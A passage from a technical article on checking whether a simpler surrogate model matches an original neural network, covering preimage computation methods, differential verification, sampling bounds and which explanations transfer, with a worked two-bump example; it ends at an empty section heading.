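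Comparing shapes therefore can't determine the scale or direction of the outputs. For example, g = 1 − f has the same level sets as f but ranks all inputs in reverse. If two continuous functions divide a connected, closed and bounded region into the same level sets, one must be a strictly increasing or strictly decreasing function of the other.

Scale matters when both networks use the same threshold. If g is the cube of the two-bump network f, then at a threshold of 0.5 it accepts only inputs where f is at least 0.794. This excludes the second bump and shrinks the first accepted interval from [0.5, 1.5] to about [0.794, 1.206]. If the level sets match, one query to f is enough to correct each threshold, because f's value at one point of a level set of g is its value on that entire set.

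Relabeling can also help with the slope bound. Applying the same increasing function to f, g and c changes ε and m but leaves both accepted sets unchanged. We can also cap both networks' outputs at a distance a above and below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an input where f is 40 and g is 35 then no longer contributes an error of 5. The level sets at the threshold stay the same, and the bound remains valid as long as the largest remaining error is below a.

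### What to measure for a given pair

For a particular f, g and threshold c, the following measurements would settle most of the question:

- **A proven limit on the error, ε.** Separate limits for different parts of the region are more useful than one for the whole.
- **The smallest slope of g, m, wherever g is within ε of c.** This includes the kinks and requires no access to f. The level sets are then within ε/m of each other, provided that g's level set is at least that far from the edge of the region.
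- **The share of expected inputs for which g is within ε of c.** With a proven uniform error, this share is an upper limit on the probability of disagreement. A direct count of disagreements on a sample gives an estimate instead.
- **The width of g's hidden layers.** If none is wider than the input, g can't represent an enclosed region, and one has to check on f whether there are any.
- **A plot of f against g on sampled inputs.** Points along a single rising curve other than the diagonal suggest that the level sets match but the scales differ.

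If ε/m is smaller than the distance that matters, the level sets are close enough. If it is larger, they may still be close enough, but to find out one has to examine f where g is flat and close to the threshold. A single input that f accepts and that is far from everything g accepts proves that the accepted sets are not close.

For the two-bump network, separate error limits confine this search to inputs between 4 and 5. g is zero throughout that interval, so no property of g can show whether f accepts any input there. Evaluating f at 4.5 shows that f accepts that input, which is 3 units from the nearest input that g accepts.

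## How much of a preimage can be computed and compared?

The second bump was easy to find because separate error limits narrowed the search to one unit of a single input. An image classifier has hundreds or thousands of inputs, too many for anyone to examine f by hand everywhere that g is flat. A preimage check on such a network has to either cover a whole region by computation or test a sample of points. Current methods can cover a whole region if the network is small or the region is narrow, such as the versions of one photograph that differ in only a few pixels. If the network is large and the region is wide, they can only sample.

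### Carrying outputs backwards through a layer

A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, so it has flat sides and may extend to infinity. Conditions such as "the score is at least 0.5" or "the first score is higher than the second" each describe a polyhedron of outputs. An exact method works backward from such a polyhedron, one layer at a time, to find all the inputs that produce those outputs.

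A layer computes weighted sums u = Wx + b and then applies the ReLUs, so we undo the ReLUs first. For an active unit, a condition on the output is also a condition on the weighted sum. For an inactive one, we put zero into the conditions and require only that the sum is zero or less. Every combination of active and inactive units needs its own case. The weighted sums are easier. If they have to satisfy Cu ≤ d, substituting Wx + b for u gives

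CWx ≤ d − Cb

which is a polyhedron of inputs with the same number of inequalities.

Take a layer with two inputs and two units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose we want all inputs for which h₂ − h₁ is between 0 and 1. This condition defines a single straight band in the plane of h₁ and h₂. When we work backwards to the two weighted sums, u₁ and u₂, we get four cases.

| Active units | Condition on the sums | Inputs |
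|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 ≤ u₂ − u₁ ≤ 1 | −0.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ > −x₂ |
| Only the second | u₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ ≤ −x₂ and x₂ < x₁ ≤ x₂ + 1 |
| Only the first | −u₁ ≥ 0, which is impossible | None |
| Neither | 0 is between 0 and 1, so none | x₁ ≤ −x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂ |

The band has turned into two strips and a wedge, all of them infinite. If another layer came before this one, each of the three pieces could divide again. A network with k layers of n ReLUs can therefore produce up to 2ᵏⁿ pieces, or about a million for two layers of ten units.

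The real number is usually far smaller, as with the linear pieces that OpenBox lists. Forets and Schilling, who work through a similar band, noticed that most pieces are empty when layers have many units, but an exact method still has to determine which ones.

The idea of carrying polyhedra backwards through a network predates the popularity of ReLUs. Forets and Schilling trace it to Maire, who worked with S-shaped activations and had to approximate the curves. The early methods also made assumptions that exclude ReLUs, and Forets and Schilling removed those assumptions. Nancy, Maillet and Barbier solve the layers symbolically in *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2022), so that one set of formulas gives the inputs for any output. A layer of M units can still produce up to 2ᴹ systems of inequalities, and they conclude that the exponential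 time rules out large networks.

An exact method by Matoba and Fleuret (2020) is slow even on a small network. *PREMAP* tests it on one with two hidden layers of ten units, which assigns a car's position to one of four parking lots. Each preimage had between 7 and 20 pieces, but finding them took about 53 minutes.

Approximating the preimage avoids much of this work. Forets and Schilling suggest following one of the pieces at each layer, which gives an under-approximation, or enclosing the pieces in boxes, which gives an over-approximation. In one small test, using boxes was about 100 times faster but noticeably coarser. In *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019) look for simple formulas that enclose the preimage or fit inside it at every layer. This gives compact descriptions of the inputs that lead to unsafe outputs, though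 the computation required can still grow exponentially with the number of hidden units.

### Polytopes from linear bounds

*PREMAP*, whose journal version appeared in 2025, avoids most of the case distinctions by replacing ReLUs with straight lines. A polytope is a polyhedron that doesn't extend to infinity. The method builds a union of polytopes inside the preimage, or one around it:

1. Choose a box of inputs, and write each condition on the outputs as s(x) ≥ 0, where s is one more weighted sum at the end of the network.
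2. Find a range for every ReLU's weighted sum u within the box. If u can lie anywhere from a negative number l to a positive number r, then αu ≤ ReLU(u) ≤ r(u − l)/(r − l) for any α from 0 to 1. Combine these lines across the layers into one linear function below s and one above it.
3. Take the inputs in the box where the lower function is at least zero. They form a polytope inside the preimage. For a polytope around the preimage, use the upper function.
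4. Adjust the values of α to make the inner polytope larger or the outer one smaller.
5. Split the part of the box with the largest remaining gap in volume, and repeat steps 2 to 4 on both halves.
6. Stop when the inner polytopes fill a chosen share of the preimage's volume, such as 90%, or the outer ones exceed it by no more than a chosen margin. Random points supply the estimates of volume.

The second bump shows why splitting matters. Between 4 and 5, the two-bump network computes

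f(x) = 1.2(x − 4) − 2.4 ReLU(x − 4.5)

and only this ReLU can switch. The upper line for the ReLU gives a lower bound on f that is zero throughout, so at a threshold of 0.5 the inner approximation is empty. The outer one is [4.417, 5] with α = 0 and [4, 4.583] with α = 1. If we split at 4.5, the ReLU no longer switches within either half. Both bounds then equal f, and the two halves give [4.417, 4.5] and [4.5, 4.583], which together are exactly the accepted interval.

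A split can divide the range of one input or separate the case where one ReLU is active from the case where it is inactive. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, but halving each of d inputs once makes 2ᵈ boxes, so PREMAP splits on ReLUs for images.

The results below are for the parking network, nine aircraft-collision networks and three controllers. The controllers balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and bring an aircraft into formation. The inner polytopes had to fill 90% of the preimage in the first two rows and 75% in the others. The ranges for the controllers cover three sizes of input box.

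| Task | Exact method | Inner polytopes | Number of inner polytopes | Outer polytopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 53 minutes | 1.1 s | 4 | 1.1 s |
| Aircraft collision | 106 minutes | 10.8 s | 15 | 1.0 s |
| Pole on a cart | Could not run | 13–31 s | 25–66 | 2–11 s |
| Spacecraft | Could not run | 14–76 s | 18–97 | 2–72 s |
| Aircraft formation | Could not run | 183–590 s | 211–677 | 19–42 s |

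The pole and spacecraft controllers have two hidden layers of 64 units, and the formation controller has two of 256. The tests on these controllers cover whole ranges of the inputs. The tests on handwritten digits cover a much narrower region, consisting of one image and small changes to it. On a digit network with six layers of 100 units, PREMAP filled 75% of the preimage in 29 seconds when every pixel could change by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When every pixel could change by 0.09, it needed 366 seconds and 563 polytopes. When a central patch of four by four pixels could take any values, it filled only 43% in over eight minutes.

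A set of polytopes is more informative than the result from an ordinary verifier, a program that tries to prove one statement about all inputs in a region. On one pole-balancing problem, a leading verifier called α,β-CROWN reported that the network did not always choose the required action. PREMAP described nearly 95% of the inputs for which the network did choose that action. Someone comparing a surrogate with its original needs this kind of detail, because two imperfectly matched networks will disagree on some inputs and it is useful to know which ones.

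The method proves that its polytopes are correct but only estimates the coverage percentages, and an approximation with high coverage can still miss a small region. If the narrow accepted interval of the two-bump network were a tenth of its actual width, the wide interval would make up 98.4% of the preimage, and the method could stop at 90% without including any of the narrow one. An over-approximation must include both intervals, so an auditor who worries about stray regions should ask for outer polytopes of F, even though inner ones give a coverage figure that is easier to quote.

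### The faster successor on images

Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, made three changes to PREMAP. After each split, they tighten the bounds on other units, including those in earlier layers. They choose the next ReLU to split by how much uncertainty the split should remove, whereas PREMAP chose splits to divide the sample points evenly. They also draw new sample points when part of the region has too few left.

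When both versions split on ReLUs, the new one cut the time for the aircraft-collision networks from 5.6 to 0.16 seconds. For the spacecraft, it reached 75% coverage in 37 seconds, while the old version stopped at 57% after ten minutes. But splitting on ReLUs works poorly for these tasks. On the formation controller, the new version reached only 21% in ten minutes, while the original PREMAP had reached 75% by splitting on inputs.

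The advance is larger on images. Björklund and colleagues tested classifiers of traffic signs, house numbers and general photographs, all 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels. Some networks had three hidden layers of 300 units, and others were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. For 500 traffic-sign images, they let a patch of between three by three and six by six pixels take any colours and aimed for 90% coverage within ten minutes. On the convolutional network, the new version finished 358 cases and the old one 244. Excluding cases that finished at the first step, the counts were 185 and 54 out of 342.

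These results cover whole regions for networks of a useful kind, though at most 108 of the 3,072 input numbers vary at a time. They can establish how a network classifies one sign with any sticker in one place, but not the set of all images that it accepts as a stop sign. The new version also skips a branch when none of its sample points fall there. The inner polytopes remain valid, but it would miss a small accepted region in that branch.

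### A surrogate whose preimages are known

Instead of working out the preimages of both networks, one could choose a surrogate whose preimages need no working out. The ellipsoid model of Hess and Feuerriegel, published in September 2026 under the name TRIO, has this property. Its output is

g(x) = the smallest of βᵣ + φᵣ(dᵣ(x)) for r = 1, …, Q

where dᵣ(x) = √((x − cᵣ)ᵀ Aᵣ (x − cᵣ))

Each of the Q components is a bowl. Its lowest point has height βᵣ and lies at the centre cᵣ, the matrix Aᵣ stretches it in different directions, and the increasing function φᵣ determines how steeply it rises. The output at x is the height of the lowest bowl there. So g(x) is at most s exactly when at least one bowl is no higher than s at x, which means

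dᵣ(x) ≤ φᵣ⁻¹(s − βᵣ)

This inequality describes a solid ellipsoid, and the preimage of all outputs up to s is the union of these ellipsoids. φᵣ can be a large neural network, but for a given s it affects the preimage only through one number, the ellipsoid's radius. Computing all the radii took 0.07 seconds with φᵣ networks of 500,000 parameters in total.

For sets of high outputs, one turns the bowls upside down and takes the highest. Two components are then enough for the two-bump network:

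g(x) = max(1 − |x − 1|, 0.6 − 1.2|x − 4.5|)

At a threshold of 0.5, the first accepts [0.5, 1.5] and the second accepts [4.417, 4.583]. The accepted sets match those of f at every positive threshold, although g is 1.2 too low at x = 6. Replacing negative outputs with zero removes the error.

The theorem that such a model can come within any ε of a continuous function doesn't give the number of components needed. A sufficient number follows from a second theorem, which covers functions whose slope never exceeds some limit L. If every input is within a distance h of some centre, there is a TRIO model with those centres whose error is at most Lh at every input. The construction puts a bowl at each centre, with its bottom at f(cᵣ) − Lh/2, and the bowl rises by L/(2h) times the squared distance from the centre. For the two-bump network, L is 1.2 and Q evenly spaced centres put every input within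 3/Q of a centre, so the error is at most 3.6/Q. This bound requires 37 components to guarantee an error below 0.1, which ensures that the surrogate accepts the input 4.5.

With Q components and d inputs, the guaranteed error shrinks like Q^(−1/d). Halving it takes twice as many components for one input, about 1,000 times as many for ten inputs, and an infeasible number for an image. This guarantee covers the hardest functions with a given slope, so a well-placed set of ellipsoids may do much better, as two ellipsoids did here. But the theory gives no reason to expect that TRIO can imitate an arbitrary image classifier with a manageable number of components.

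Hess and Feuerriegel tested TRIO on known functions and a simulator of an electricity grid. On a standard test function with two inputs, they measured the overlap between the model's preimage and the true one as the volume of their intersection divided by the volume of their union. TRIO scored 0.96, and its preimage took 0.01 seconds to write down after training. For an ordinary network trained on the same function, the successor to PREMAP scored 0.80 after 228 seconds. The two times are for different tasks, because the slower method describes a network that someone already has. TRIO's overlap also depended on the function, falling from 0.99 to 0.84 across a family of increasingly wavy functions. TRIO's preimages are exact for TRIO, but how well they fit anything else has to be measured.

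Nobody has yet demonstrated TRIO as a surrogate for a trained network, but it would suit that role when there are few inputs. One would query f, fit the model to the answers, and read off G as a union of ellipsoids, after which only f would need examining. The accepted set of an extracted decision tree with single-feature questions is just as easy to read off, and it is a union of boxes, which most verifiers take as input. The smallest box around a ball in ten dimensions has about 400 times the ball's volume, so a verifier that has to use the box may fail because of inputs that g never accepted.

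There may be a way around this for ellipsoids. Hess and Feuerriegel give a formula for the lowest value of a linear function a·x on an ellipsoid with radius R:

a·c − R √(aᵀA⁻¹a)

One could compute PREMAP's linear lower bound on f over the surrounding box, then minimise that bound over the ellipsoid alone. If the minimum is at least the threshold, f accepts the whole ellipsoid.

### Checking one piece at a time

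Once the pieces of G have been computed, the surrogate-to-original check becomes an ordinary verification problem for each piece. The verifier either proves that f(x) ≥ c throughout the piece, finds an input where f(x) < c, or runs out of time. If it runs out of time, one can split the piece and try again without redoing the pieces already proved. Even an unfinished check can therefore give a useful partial result, such as a list of the parts of G on which f is proved to agree with the surrogate.

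In the two-bump example, the only piece is [0.5, 1.5]. If we split it at 1, no ReLU switches inside either half, and the lowest value of f on either half is 0.5, which proves G ⊆ F.

The other direction works the same way on the set that g rejects. With a threshold on a single score, the rejected outputs also form a polyhedron, so PREMAP can compute their preimage too. For TRIO, the rejected set is everything outside all the ellipsoids, and one would have to cover it with small boxes.

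If both sets are approximate, proving G ⊆ F requires showing that an over-approximation of G lies inside an under-approximation of F. Proving F ⊆ G requires an over-approximation of F inside an under-approximation of G. Comparing two under-approximations proves neither inclusion, even if they coincide.

### Bounding the difference directly

When the surrogate is a compressed copy of the original, analysing the two separately is wasteful. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with the functions 2.1x and 2x, for x between −1 and 1. The first ranges from −2.1 to 2.1 and the second from −2 to 2. From these ranges alone, the functions could differ by as much as 4.1. But both receive the same x, so their difference is 0.1x, which is at most 0.1 in size.

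Their method pairs each unit of one network with the matching unit of the other and tracks the difference through the layers. If h_f and h_g are the two networks' values in one layer and Δ = h_g − h_f, then the weighted sums in the next layer differ by

W_g Δ + (W_g − W_f) h_f + (b_g − b_f)

The difference between the two networks at a layer is small when the difference at the previous layer and the changes in the weights are small. The ReLUs can't enlarge the difference at any unit. When the final bound is too loose, ReluDiff splits the input region where the difference between the two networks' slopes has the most effect, then repeats the calculation.

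The two-bump surrogate is a pruned copy of its original, with the last three output weights set to zero. The hidden units are therefore identical, and the outputs differ by

g(x) − f(x) = −1.2 ReLU(x − 4) + 2.4 ReLU(x − 4.5) − 1.2 ReLU(x − 5)

All three units are inactive up to x = 4, and beyond x = 5 all three are active and their contributions cancel. Splitting at 4, 4.5 and 5 proves that the error is zero outside the interval from 4 to 5 and at most 0.6 inside it. These are the separate limits that made the second bump easy to find.

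Paulsen and colleagues tried the method on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, digit recognition and recognising human activities. It proved 745 of 842 properties, and no other tool proved more than 413. They also tested whether each tool could prove that a network equals itself. ReluDiff did so in under a second, while one other tool timed out after several hours and another could not have succeeded however long it ran. *NeuroDiff* (2020), a direct successor, uses finer approximations and reports further speed-ups of several orders of magnitude.

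Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, track the difference between two networks with zonotopes, which are symmetric, flat-sided shapes that computers can pass through weighted sums without loss. Their tool, VeryDiff, was typically more than ten times faster than earlier ones at proving that outputs differ by less than ε. But tracking the difference did not help prove that two classifiers choose the same class, and they argue that no version of the approach could. The obstacle is again the boundary between classes, where a bound on the difference does not show whether the classifiers agree.

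They therefore propose a weaker requirement, that the two networks agree wherever the original is confident. VeryDiff could prove this for large parts of the input space, including for pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN. This is a sensible compromise for a deployed copy, but it leaves out the inputs near the original's decision boundaries, which are the ones that matter to someone trying to locate those boundaries.

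Teuber and colleagues also proved that checking for equal classes is coNP-complete, as was already known for ε-equivalence. A disagreement is quick to confirm once found, but every known method for proving that there are none takes exponential time in the worst case. Better tools can raise the practical limit but probably can't remove it.

*MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of a proof about the original network to verify compressed versions. These parts carried over well to networks with rounded weights but less well to pruned ones, apparently because pruning changes which units are active together. This is discouraging for surrogates, which usually differ from their originals by more than rounding. According to *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026), *SimCert* (2026) replaces the proof with a certificate of similar behaviour that holds with a stated probability.

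Two other papers compare two runs of the same network on slightly different inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies VeryDiff's technique to this problem, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) adds systematic splitting to bounds on paired units. Better splitting should help with surrogates too, but comparing a network with itself is easier than comparing it with a surrogate because both runs use the same weights.

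All these methods need a natural pairing of units between the two networks. VeryDiff handles layers of different widths by adding idle units to the narrower one, but it requires both networks to have the same number of layers. One could pad a shallow surrogate with layers that pass values on unchanged, but the paired units would then be largely unrelated, and the bound on their difference would be no better than one from two separate analyses. A decision tree or TRIO has nothing to pair with the network's units.

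### What a sample can establish

Sampling needs only queries to the two models. The rule that n draws without a disagreement limit its rate to about 3/n comes from a short calculation. If f and g disagree on a share p of some distribution of inputs, the chance that n independent draws all show agreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If the failure rate were 1% or more, 300 draws without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. So after 300 such draws, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. One failure among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

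The limit applies only to the distribution the draws came from. For the two-bump pair, 300 uniform draws between 0 and 6 would almost certainly hit the narrow interval that only f accepts. If the inputs range from 0 to 60, all 300 draws miss it 43% of the time. The resulting limit of 1% on disagreement would be correct, since the actual rate is 0.28%, but it couldn't be used to determine whether f accepts anything that g doesn't.

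Each direction of the preimage check also needs its own draws, from G or from F. Drawing from G is easy when the preimage is explicit, because one can sample its ellipsoids, boxes or polytopes directly. For polytopes, Björklund and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling, which starts at a point inside the polytope, picks a random direction, and moves to a random point on the part of the line in that direction that lies inside the polytope. Successive points are correlated, so the 300-draw rule applies only if one takes many steps between recorded draws.

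Drawing random inputs from F is harder. One can draw inputs from the whole region and keep those f accepts, but this fails when accepted inputs are rare. Search methods find accepted inputs even for large networks. Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) did so for two 12-layer image transformers in *Inverting Neural Networks*. But inputs found this way are not random draws from F, so they can't be used to bound the failure rate.

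Reusing a sample also invalidates the limit. If the builder corrects the surrogate after each failure and retests it on the same 300 inputs, the surrogate will eventually pass regardless of how it behaves on other inputs, so the final test needs newly drawn inputs.

### Sizes reached and what would extend them

| Method | Networks reached | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Exact polyhedra | Two hidden layers of 10 units, but not two of 64 | The whole range of two inputs |
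| Polytopes from linear bounds, controllers | Two hidden layers of 256 units | A box of possible states |
| Polytopes from linear bounds, images | Convolutional, with 28,800 units in the first layer | One image with a patch of up to 6 by 6 pixels |
| TRIO | Its own models, with up to 500,000 parameters | The whole space, for functions of few inputs |
| Difference bounds | Aircraft networks with six hidden layers of 50 units, digit classifiers and pruned jet classifiers | A stated region, for networks with matching layers |
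| Sampling | Any network that one can query | A stated distribution, with a small failure rate left open |

For polytopes, analysis time depends more on the number of ReLUs that can switch within the region than on the number of weights. The convolutional networks of Björklund and colleagues have fewer parameters than their fully connected ones but were slower to analyse because they have many more units. It would therefore help to train the original so that fewer of its units switch, or to divide a question about all inputs into questions about narrow regions. *PREMAP* suggests combining its method with Invprop, another preimage method, which uses the conditions on the output to tighten the bounds on earlier layers. Björklund and colleagues name transformers as a future goal, so a whole-region check on a language model is still some way off.

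The surrogate is easier to change than f, because a builder can choose its form before fitting it. With a tree of a few dozen leaves or a TRIO model of a few dozen ellipsoids, only f remains to be verified, one piece at a time. If f is too large even for that, the pieces can still guide the sampling. Three hundred draws from each piece of G would limit the failure rate separately for every piece, including small ones that draws from the whole of G would rarely land in. With 40 pieces, that is 12,000 queries. For all 40 limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each piece would need about 670 draws, or 26,800 in total.

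## Which explanations carry over from the surrogate to the original?

Some explanations taken from a surrogate are certain to hold for the original if the outputs of f and g are close enough, but others can be false however close the outputs are. The table assumes that both networks accept inputs scoring at least c, and that their outputs differ by at most ε everywhere in the region concerned. S is a set of features of an input x.

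| Claim about the original f | What g has to satisfy |
|---|---|
| Holding the features in S fixed guarantees acceptance | g ≥ c + ε whatever values the other features take |
| S without feature i no longer guarantees acceptance | g < c − ε for some values of i and the features outside S |
| Changing x to x′ turns a rejection into an acceptance | g(x) < c − ε and g(x′) ≥ c + ε |
| No change smaller than r turns the rejection into an acceptance | g < c − ε at every input closer to x than r |
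| f has a certain slope at x | No condition on g's outputs is enough |

### Sufficient reasons

If a network would accept an applicant with a given income and debt whatever the applicant's age and address, then income and debt are a sufficient reason for the acceptance. Suppose that S is a sufficient reason for g with a margin of ε, so that g(x′) ≥ c + ε for every x′ that agrees with x on S. For each of those inputs,

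f(x′) ≥ g(x′) − ε ≥ c

so S is a sufficient reason for f too. The error bound has to hold for every combination of values that the other features can take, including combinations that no real applicant has. A fidelity score from a sample of applicants doesn't provide that.

Claims that a feature is necessary can fail to carry over. Take three features between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.5, and the functions

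g(x) = 0.46x₁ + 0.12x₂

f(x) = 0.51x₁ + 0.07x₂

The networks f and g differ by at most 0.05, and both give the input (1, 1, 1) a score of 0.58, which is above 0.55, so x₁ and x₂ together are a sufficient reason for both. For g this reason is also minimal, meaning that removing either feature makes it insufficient. Without x₂, g can fall to 0.46, but f can fall only to 0.51. So x₁ alone is sufficient for f, and an applicant told that x₂ mattered would have been misinformed.

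Because 0.46 is within ε of the threshold, g's output there doesn't determine whether f accepts or rejects. The claim that x₁ is necessary does carry over, because without x₁ g can fall to 0.12, which is far enough below the threshold that f must reject too. This argument needs an upper bound on f, since a lower bound can prove that a reason is sufficient but not that a feature is necessary.

### Reasons from a network with merged neurons

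*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) uses a surrogate with its own error bounds. The paper explains image classifiers, so a reason is a set of pixels that guarantees the class when held fixed, as long as no other pixel changes by more than a set radius. The standard way to find a minimal reason is to start with all pixels fixed, free them one at a time, and use a verifier to check each time whether the class could now change. This takes one query per pixel, and each query can be slow on a large network.

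Their method runs most of the queries on a smaller network. It picks neurons in a layer that behave alike, such as sigmoid units whose outputs are all close to 1, and computes an interval containing each neuron's output for every allowed image. It then removes these neurons and adds their intervals, multiplied by their outgoing weights, to the biases of the next layer. For example, three units with outputs between 0.98 and 1 and outgoing weights of 2 are replaced by a bias term between 5.88 and 6. The reduced network therefore gives a range for each class score instead of a single number.

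The proof that its sufficient reasons hold for the original goes layer by layer. At the input, both networks receive the same image. Suppose that at some layer the original's values lie within the reduced network's ranges. The original's weighted sums in the next layer have two parts. The part from the neurons that remain lies within its range by assumption, and the part from the removed neurons lies within the interval added to the bias. Applying the activation to the whole range keeps the original's value inside it. At the output, each score f_j of the original therefore lies between the reduced network's limits, low_j and high_j. If low_t is above high_j for the predicted class t and every other class j, then

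f_t ≥ low_t > high_j ≥ f_j

and the original chooses t for every allowed image.

A minimal explanation for the reduced network may not be minimal for the original. Bassan and colleagues give an example with three inputs and two classes. With features 2 and 3 fixed, the reduced network's scores range from 12 to 28 for one class and from 31 to 59 for the other. These ranges don't overlap, so the decision is settled. With only feature 3 fixed, the ranges are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap. The reduced network therefore needs both features, although feature 3 alone is sufficient for the original. Separating one of the three merged neurons narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, and the proof then succeeds with feature 3 alone. The example simplifies how the ranges combine.

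Bassan and colleagues build this repair into the search:

1. Fix all pixels, and order them so that those with the least effect on the output come first.
2. Free the next pixel and build a reduced network with 10% of the neurons.
3. If the verifier proves that the class cannot change, leave the pixel free and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, take an image on which the reduced network fails and run the original on it. If the original's class changes, keep the pixel fixed and return to step 2.
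5. If the original's class doesn't change, the failure came from the reduction. Restore another 10% of the neurons and repeat from step 3, using the whole original if necessary.

The final reason is sufficient and minimal for the original network, and the standard method would find the same one. It need not be the smallest possible reason, because the result depends on the order of the pixels. On handwritten digits, reasons averaged 231 pixels when the method went through the pixels in their plain order, and 153 when it started with the least influential.

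The table compares the standard method, which uses only the original network, with the method that starts from reduced networks. The times are averages for complete searches, and the sizes are the average numbers of fixed pixels in searches stopped by a time limit.

| Images | Time, original only | Time, reduced first | Time limit | Size, original only | Size, reduced first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
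| Digits (784 pixels) | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| Photographs (1,024 pixels) | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs (1,024 pixels) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

The saving is between 36% and 56%, but explaining a single traffic sign still takes almost three hours. Anchors, a popular method that tests sampled changes instead of proving that its reasons are sufficient, takes about a second. Its reasons were sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 3% of the photographs and 17% of the signs.

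A reason is guaranteed to be "sufficient" only when the changes to the other pixels are small. The radius was 0.01 for digits and signs and 0.001 for photographs, and changes of that size would be invisible if pixels run from 0 to 1. A reason of 204 pixels doesn't show that the network would recognise the digit from those pixels alone. The size of a reason also depends heavily on the radius. For digits, the average rose from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 219 at 0.012. The standard method has the same limitation.

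Bassan and colleagues suggest that people can learn from watching a reason shrink as neurons are restored to the reduced network. The benefit is doubtful, because the extra pixels at coarse levels appear due to loose ranges, not because the original network depends on them. The method also builds a new reduced network for each query, so nobody would study one in place of f. A surrogate can therefore yield exactly true explanations without being a good description of the original.

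### Regions computed on the original itself

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the search without a surrogate by passing intervals through the full original network. If the intervals prove that freeing a feature can't change the class, the method drops it from the reason. The intervals can't prove that a feature is necessary, because they may be wider than the network's true ranges, so an exact solver checks each feature they don't rule out, using the intervals to simplify the problem. The method cut explanation times by up to 89%.

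*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) also works on the original network, but describes a region of inputs instead of a set of fixed features. The method starts with an input s that the network puts in class c and builds two formulas. The first requires the input to equal s. The second encodes the network and requires its output to be a class other than c. These formulas contradict each other, and a solver can extract a third formula, called a Craig interpolant, from a proof of the contradiction. The interpolant follows from the first formula, contradicts the second, and uses only the input features as variables. It therefore describes a region that contains s and in which the network puts every input in class c.

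In the two-bump example, starting from x = 1, the interpolant could be 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1.5 or a narrower range. With more features, an interpolant can express relations between them that a list of fixed features cannot, such as a blood pressure limit that depends on age.

On a network with 50 hidden units that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 features, computing an explanation as a formula took 0.04 seconds and one call to the solver. A minimal sufficient reason took 13 calls, and widening it into an interval for each feature took about 40. But the formulas were hard to read, with an average of 51 inequalities, and cutting them to about four took 17 seconds. For a digit classifier with 200 hidden units, the formulas had from 209 to more than 67,000 inequalities depending on the algorithm, and Labbaf and colleagues could not fully simplify them within two hours. Running time also rose considerably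 as they increased the number of hidden layers from one to four.

A surrogate adds little when explaining a single decision by a network this small, since a region proved on f needs no ε. But these regions are local, so one that starts from x = 1 would not normally reach the second bump, and an auditor would need another way to find a starting input there. A surrogate is more useful when f is too large for the solver or when someone wants an overview.

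### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would reverse a decision, such as "with €3,000 more income, you would have got the loan". The nearest counterfactual for g is the riskiest one to give the applicant, because it lies on g's boundary, where f could give either answer. A change that takes g to at least c + ε is safe. If the slope of g is at least m beyond the boundary, going ε/m farther is enough. For ε = 0.05 and a slope of 0.1 per €1,000, that means another €500 of income.

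Anyone who can query f can skip the margin and test the change directly, but no single query can confirm that it is the smallest change that works. Suppose someone in the two-bump example has x = 3.5, which both networks reject. The nearest input that g accepts is 1.5, two units lower. The original network f also accepts 1.5, so this change works. But f accepts 4.417 too, less than one unit higher, so the change based on g is more than twice as large as needed.

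### Gradients and saliency maps

A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each feature, and a saliency map shows the sizes of these rates as a picture. Closeness in output guarantees nothing about either. Let

f(x) = g(x) + ε sin(x/ε²)

f and g never differ by more than ε. But the slope of the added term is cos(x/ε²)/ε, so for ε = 0.01 the slopes of f and g differ by up to 100. If g(x) = x, the slope of f ranges from −99 to 101, and f is falling on almost half of the line. By the slope bound, the level sets of f and g are still within 0.01 of each other. Someone could therefore use g to determine which inputs f accepts, but not whether f rises or falls at a given point.

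With two features, the saliency maps can rank the features in opposite orders. Let g(x) = x₁ and f(x) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(10,000x₂). The map for g marks only x₁, while at most inputs the map for f marks x₂ far more strongly than x₁. Yet changing x₂ by any amount changes f by at most 0.02, so the surrogate's map is arguably a better guide to f than f's own map.

Explanations based on larger changes do carry over. If we change the value of one feature, the resulting change in output differs between f and g by at most 2ε. Over a distance d, their average slopes therefore differ by at most 2ε/d, which is 0.02 for ε = 0.01 and d = 1. The 2ε limit also applies to Shapley values, which measure a feature's importance by averaging the effect of adding it to different sets of other features, as long as both calculations fill in missing features in the same way.

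Gradient explanations can carry over when f − g is smooth. If the slope of f − g never changes faster than M per unit of distance, then away from the edges of the region the slopes of f and g differ by at most √(2εM), which is 0.14 for M = 1 and ε = 0.01. ReLU networks change slope abruptly, so no such M exists for them, and one has to compare the slopes piece by piece.

### Rudin's case against surrogates

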